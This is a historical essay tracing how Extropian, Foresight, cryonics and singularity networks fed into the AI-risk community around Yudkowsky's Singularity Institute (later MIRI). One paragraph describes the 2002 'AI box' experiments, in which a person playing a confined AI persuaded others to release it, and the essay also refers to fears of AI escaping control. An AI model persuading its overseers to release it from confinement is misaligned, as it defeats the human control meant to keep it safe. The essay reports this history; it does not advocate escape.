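The Extropians came closest to turning this mixture into a creed. Max O'Connor, an Oxford student from Bristol, became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and renamed himself Max More. In 1988 he and a fellow student who used the name T. O. Morrow started a magazine called *Extropy*. Its first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

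"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". He called Extropianism one form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) lists the Extropians' five principles of the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The fifth made the group political, because it drew on Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand for the belief that free markets create order and the state obstructs it.

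McClellan (1995) visited the Extropy Institute for the *Observer* and described it in *The Tomorrow People* as an upstairs office in More's flat. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed its list. More proposed private ownership of the air and the oceans as a cure for pollution. One regular, who built props for science-fiction films, had signed a cryonics contract after a car crash and come to Extropianism from there. McClellan says many other members also came by way of cryonics. More later became Alcor's president and chief executive.

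Foresight's own circle had fewer links to the Extropians. Drexler addressed the first Extropian conference, at Sunnyvale in 1994, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote. McClellan names Robin Hanson, later an economist, as chief among the magazine's thinkers, and McCray thanks Hanson, Merkle and the programmer Mark Miller for research material or interviews. All three were useful sources for McCray, but that doesn't make Merkle or Miller an Extropian. Goertzel goes further and lists Minsky, Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the well-known names behind the movement. For Drexler, at least, the firm evidence is a conference talk, which doesn't establish such a role, since he spoke to many audiences.

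McCray says very little about the Extropians. His 2012 essay mentions them only in a note, in the title of a 1994 *Wired* article from which he takes the line "immortality is mathematical, not mystical". Anyone connecting Foresight with the Extropians therefore has to rely mostly on the movement's own texts and on reporters such as McClellan.

### Two kinds of transhumanism

McCray doesn't much like what became of transhumanism. In *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, McCray (2017) starts with British scientists between the wars. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, imagined people settling in space, replacing their organs with machines and eventually preserving their memories in electronic form. The biologist Julian Huxley supplied the word "transhumanism" for the faith that humanity could transcend itself. McCray dates the word to 1927, but the passage he quotes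 comes from a 1957 essay by Huxley.

McCray says transhumanism stayed low-key until the late 1980s, when a small group in coastal California took it up. "In California, the net and nanotechnology met Narcissus," he writes. He argues that Bernal and Huxley had pictured changes that might benefit society as a whole, while the Californians cared about perfecting themselves.

Many of the Extropians' own statements support him. More told McClellan that Extropians worried about the environment because they planned to be around for a long time: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." He also insisted that the benefits would trickle down to everyone, though Goertzel, who knew several Extropians, noticed that they paid little attention to how that would happen.

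McCray's contrast works less well for transhumanism after the mid-1990s. In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for people who did not share the Extropians' politics. More also revised his principles, replacing "spontaneous order" with a milder commitment to an "open society". The members' politics changed less. In a 2002 poll that Hughes cites, 56 per cent of respondents from the Extropian list still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

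### Did they share an outlook?

These groups shared a dislike of limits but little else. O'Neill was wary of Leary and, according to Mody, had mixed feelings about his young supporters generally. The space movement drew support from both Jerry Brown, California's Democratic governor, and Ronald Reagan. In the early 1980s it split over weapons in space, with some activists content to let the military lead. An L5 conference could easily have included both libertarians who wanted the government out of space and campaigners for a vast federal missile shield.

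Attitudes to danger also differed. Goertzel describes the Extropians as wanting to advance every technology as fast as possible, and Hughes says that members of their list generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. Drexler told the Lake Tahoe audience that he learned in 1982 of a new microscope that could position a needle to within a fraction of an atom's width, but kept quiet about it because it might be a shortcut to a technology he thought very dangerous. He considered nanotechnology inevitable and didn't want to stop it, but he preferred that it come "later rather than sooner" so that institutions could prepare.

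McCray also says the connection with cryonics did not help Drexler win over academic scientists, and cites Calvin Quate's remark that Drexler was "too far out". The remark, as McCray quotes it, doesn't mention cryonics, so it is weak evidence. CASTAC offers better evidence of the stigma. It reports that the Society for Cryobiology, the professional body for scientists who study life at low temperatures, denies membership to anyone who freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. The scientists best placed to judge Drexler's claims about frozen tissue therefore had a professional reason to avoid the people most excited by those claims. Journalists had no such reason, and from the late 1980s tiny machines repairing cells became a standard feature of press stories about nanotechnology.

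## Did the singularity and AI-risk communities grow out of these networks?

McCray places believers in the singularity alongside the nanotechnologists and cryonicists, but he does not say that one group produced the other. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee what follows. Some people who had looked forward to it later came to fear it and helped start the AI-risk community, the people and organisations who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. The best-documented case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was in contact with Foresight's circle by 2000.

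### What McCray wrote

McCray's 2012 essay discusses only one promoter of the singularity at any length, Ray Kurzweil, whom McCray calls "an excellent example of a visioneer". Kurzweil invented a machine that reads print aloud, and Marvin Minsky was his mentor at MIT. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the singularity to a much larger audience. He expected billions of microscopic robots to enhance people's bodies and brains and carry them in and out of virtual reality, so the future he predicted depended on something like Drexler's nanotechnology. McCray calls such scenarios "a form of secular millenarianism".

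The label fits Kurzweil less well than it fits O'Neill. O'Neill calculated how fast his colonies would have to spin. Kurzweil had made his name as an engineer with commercial products, but he argued for the singularity mostly by extending trends. By 2017 McCray had lost patience with that method. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, had announced Singularity University in 2009, and executives were paying $12,000 or more for a week there. McCray suggested that the executives would benefit more from a few community college classes, where they might learn not to base a business plan on "cherry-picked" examples of exponential growth.

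McCray links Singularity University to the older networks. It was based at NASA's Ames Research Center, where O'Neill had worked on space colonies and others later modelled molecular machines. McCray wrote that it suggested "a Californian convergence of past and future visioneering". He mentions the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, only in an endnote to that passage. He lists it among Californian groups that "advocate similar ideas" and says its goal is to develop friendly AI, but he doesn't say where it came from.

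The two organisations were less alike than the note implies. According to Maisonneuve (2010), Yudkowsky used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings. He once asked whether the singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was promoting a continuation of the last century's progress under a new name, and that the real singularity might be frightening and would require people to intervene.

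McCray's best-known remarks on AI risk come from the same 2017 essay. He wrote that Elon Musk and other celebrities had made headlines with their fears about AI. Their interest, he said, had created "a cottage industry" of think tanks studying existential risks, partly funded by technology companies and their executives. A cynic, he wrote, "might be so bold as to suggest" that the enterprise was "a self-licking ice cream cone", slang for an organisation that exists mainly to sustain itself. A realist "might argue" that Silicon Valley's real problems had less to do with future AI than with the ordinary human stupidity that was already damaging civil society.

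He doesn't present either view as his own, though his tone suggests some sympathy with both. But his history is weak here. The Singularity Institute dates from 2000, long before Musk's warnings, so celebrity interest can't have created it. He also discusses the investor Peter Thiel at length but doesn't mention the money Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute.

McCray returned to the subject in *README*, his 2025 book about books on computing. An extract, *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, reports that OpenAI's founders acted partly out of fear that future AI would threaten humanity's existence. McCray notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom shared this fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and says that Bostrom's concerns "come from a long lineage". He names Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who warned in the 1940s about replacing people with machines, as a forerunner, but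 doesn't mention Foresight or the singularity. According to Computer History Museum's *Read Me* (2026), he went back to early computing again when he discussed the book in public in January 2026. He talked about Edmund Berkeley, who warned in 1949 that computers could be dangerous without robust ethics, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who was disturbed that users believed his chatbot had empathy.

### From an email list to an institute

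This audience encountered the idea of a singularity well before it encountered Yudkowsky. In 1983, *Omni* published a short essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that accelerating technology would bring human history to "a kind of singularity", after which humans would no longer be able to understand the world.

The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject to November 1996, when he was 17. On 1 January 2000 he published "The Plan to Singularity" and posted it to three email lists, including the Extropians'. That May he issued a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a superhuman machine, "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering".

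This was a meeting for Foresight's senior associates. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* has photographs of some attendees, including Drexler, Merkle, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and Bill Joy, whose warning in *Wired* had just appeared. The captions do not name Yudkowsky. His rush to finish the paper shows that he wanted to reach the people at the meeting, but he may not have met any of them there.

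Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. It applied for charitable status, and when this was granted the following April, Yudkowsky announced it on Foresight's website. The notice, which the Foresight Institute has preserved, gives his title as "Senior Associate", a title the site also gave Kurzweil. It includes a request for donations and a plan to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. It ends with a reminder to attend a singularity session at that weekend's Foresight gathering.

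The notice is the clearest evidence that the two organisations overlapped. Foresight let Yudkowsky use its website to look for donors and gave his subject a place at its meeting. This doesn't mean that Foresight paid for the institute or gave him the idea, since he had already been writing about the singularity for more than four years. Nor was the institute a product of Silicon Valley's social life, since it was based around Atlanta until it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. McCray's idea of a textual community explains this better than his emphasis on California does, because so much of the conversation took place by email that Yudkowsky could join it from Georgia.

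People around Foresight were already arguing about whether AI might be dangerous. Its website quoted a press report in which Minsky agreed that extinction at the hands of robots "may be just around the corner" and said he was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. The site then invited readers to join in at the next gathering. When Kurzweil told a Foresight conference, around November 2000, that people would merge with machines, a graduate student called it "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history", and much of the audience giggled, according to a news story that the site reproduced.

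### The turn to danger

In its early years the Singularity Institute wanted to bring about superhuman AI, but speed was never its only aim. Its stated purpose from 2000 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky changed his mind about how hard it would be to make the AI friendly. Timelines places this change between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

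His work in those years shows the shift. In 2001 he published "Creating Friendly AI", on how to give a machine benevolent goals. The institute began developing a programming language for building such a machine that year, but cancelled it in 2003. In 2002 he ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded both times. The sample was very small, just two volunteers from a friendly email list, but the experiments were meant to challenge the assumption that people could easily keep a clever machine locked up.

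By 2005 the Singularity Institute was giving talks on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It gave one at Stanford and another at a life-extension conference run by the Immortality Institute. It also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting in 2004 and 2005. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was co-editing. The Singularity Institute was therefore taking its warnings to some of the same people who had been promised longer lives and transformed bodies. This supports the lineage claim more strongly than anything at Foresight does.

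Thiel began supporting the institute by matching other people's donations, up to $100,000, between December 2005 and February 2006. He joined its board of advisers before the campaign ended. In May 2006 the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford. Thiel and later his foundation kept funding the institute until 2015.

Thiel and Yudkowsky came to hold very different views on AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The New Statesman (2025) notes in its review that Thiel has said regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". Their past support for the same institute does not help predict what either man now wants governments to do.

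Blogs also connected the Extropians to the later AI-risk community. In November 2006 Robin Hanson, a former leading contributor to the Extropians' magazine, started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote for it, and in 2009 he started LessWrong with those posts. LessWrong became the main website of the "rationalists", people who try to improve their reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. Ben Goertzel, who had written about the Extropians in 2000, was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

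These connections explain the community's origins better than its growth. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong, and several of its larger donors found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Some of them may also have cared about cryonics or nanotechnology, but a reader of either could find the institute without having heard of Foresight. The institute also moved away from the older culture. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in 2012, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and focused on mathematical research.

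### Becker's stronger claim

The science journalist Adam Becker goes much further than McCray. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that Silicon Valley's most powerful people are pursuing an "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell (2025) summarises the argument in a sympathetic review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. In his account, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky drew on science fiction from the 1930s to the 1960s to create a loose picture of what AI might do, long before today's AI systems existed. Rationalists and philosophers concerned with the far future joined them and persuaded rich people to act. Farrell writes that believers in a coming singularity then founded OpenAI, and that some of its staff left to start Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously.

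This account explains why the companies building AI talk about both abolishing disease and ending the world, but it oversimplifies who founded them. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, came from academic research on neural networks, and McCray more carefully says that fear of AI was one reason the company was founded. Farrell also traces the line of descent through science fiction, philosophy and online discussion rather than through Foresight.

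The physicist Richard Jones, who criticised McCray's treatment of Drexler, describes the connection from his own experience. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on his blog Soft Machines, he recalls speaking at a Foresight weekend in San Francisco in 2005. He says most people there expected Drexler's nanotechnology to bring abundance and end ageing, and expected intelligent machines to merge with humanity or surpass it. The participants included dot-com millionaires, senior military-industrial figures and "the odd congressman". Jones thinks Becker is describing the same world twenty years later, with billionaires in place of the millionaires.

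Jones had come to argue against the prevailing view and later wrote a book against transhumanism, so he was not a neutral observer. But his account fits what Foresight itself was publishing in 2000 and 2001, and it is good evidence that people in that circle linked their hopes for AI with their hopes for nanotechnology. It tells us less about whether they feared AI, because the people he describes sound mostly delighted.

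Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named this family of ideas TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these ideologies lie behind both the race to build human-level AI and the warnings of extinction. A reply, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the concept is useful for pointing out the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley.

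The problem with the label is that it groups together people who disagree so much. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. If both belong to one ideology, it doesn't include a settled position on the question that matters most to either of them. The acronym works better as a list of who has been reading whom, which is roughly what McCray meant by a textual community.

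### Where else the worry came from

Wiener's warnings are older than every organisation in this history. In 1949 he drafted an article about the coming age of machines for *The New York Times*. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he used the story of "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father's wish comes true through the death of his son. Researchers now have a very similar worry, that a machine will do what people asked for in a way they never wanted. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines still, causing an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would have to be able to keep it under control. Good had therefore expressed both the hope and the fear ten years before the L5 Society existed.

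Academic computer science is a less independent source of ideas about AI risk than it may seem. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to discuss friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky. Russell could have reached similar conclusions from Wiener or Good, but by then ideas from the email lists were entering university courses.

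Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, began with different concerns. Farrell traces it to utilitarian philosophy and to practical questions such as whether mosquito nets save more lives than grander projects. Its first serious assessment of Yudkowsky's institute was unfavourable. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, explained at length why he would not recommend giving to the institute. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whom Farrell cites, found that effective altruists later did much to build AI safety into a research field. But the movement was also connected to the older networks through Bostrom, who had organised the World Transhumanist Association and was one of the philosophers who turned effective altruists' attention to the far future.

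The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim that the singularity and AI-risk communities grew out of these networks. Transhumanist email lists, Foresight's gatherings and life-extension conferences gave Yudkowsky's institute an early audience and a pool of potential donors. Without them, organised work on AI risk would probably have started later and been framed differently. But the basic argument came from mathematicians, and much of the later money and most of the later recruits probably came from elsewhere. Foresight now gives grants for AI safety and has sites in San Francisco and Berlin, but these reflect its later interests and are weak evidence of who influenced whom in 2000.

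This history doesn't show whether the worry is justified. The strength of an argument about what a superhuman machine would do depends on its premises, not on who first made it or what they believed about cryonics. But the history does affect how much weight to give agreement among believers. If a hundred people fear AI because they all read the same website, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached that view separately.

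### The cynic and the realist since 2017

McCray's 2017 remarks were about think tanks that depended on technology money. Since then, people who run AI companies have voiced the same fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of the havoc uncontrolled AI could cause, as Farrell notes, and also predicts that AI will soon cure most cancers and double the human lifespan.

McCray's cynic could find a motive here too, since warning of danger may attract donations to a think tank. Farrell argues that combining hope and alarm lets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic present themselves as humanity's protectors, but he also thinks most people in this community are probably no more hypocritical than anyone else. The cynical explanation fits Yudkowsky less well, because he wants nobody to build what those companies are trying to build.

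The realist was right that human folly was doing damage in 2017, but the contrast between present problems and "tomorrow's artificial intelligence" has become harder to maintain. In the extract from *README*, McCray describes AI as deeply embedded in industries from healthcare to finance. He recalls that it was a central issue in the 2023 writers' strike that shut down American film and television production, and he says OpenAI used some of his books without permission to train ChatGPT. These disputes are about work and ownership, not human extinction, so a realist could still say that the think tanks are studying the wrong danger.
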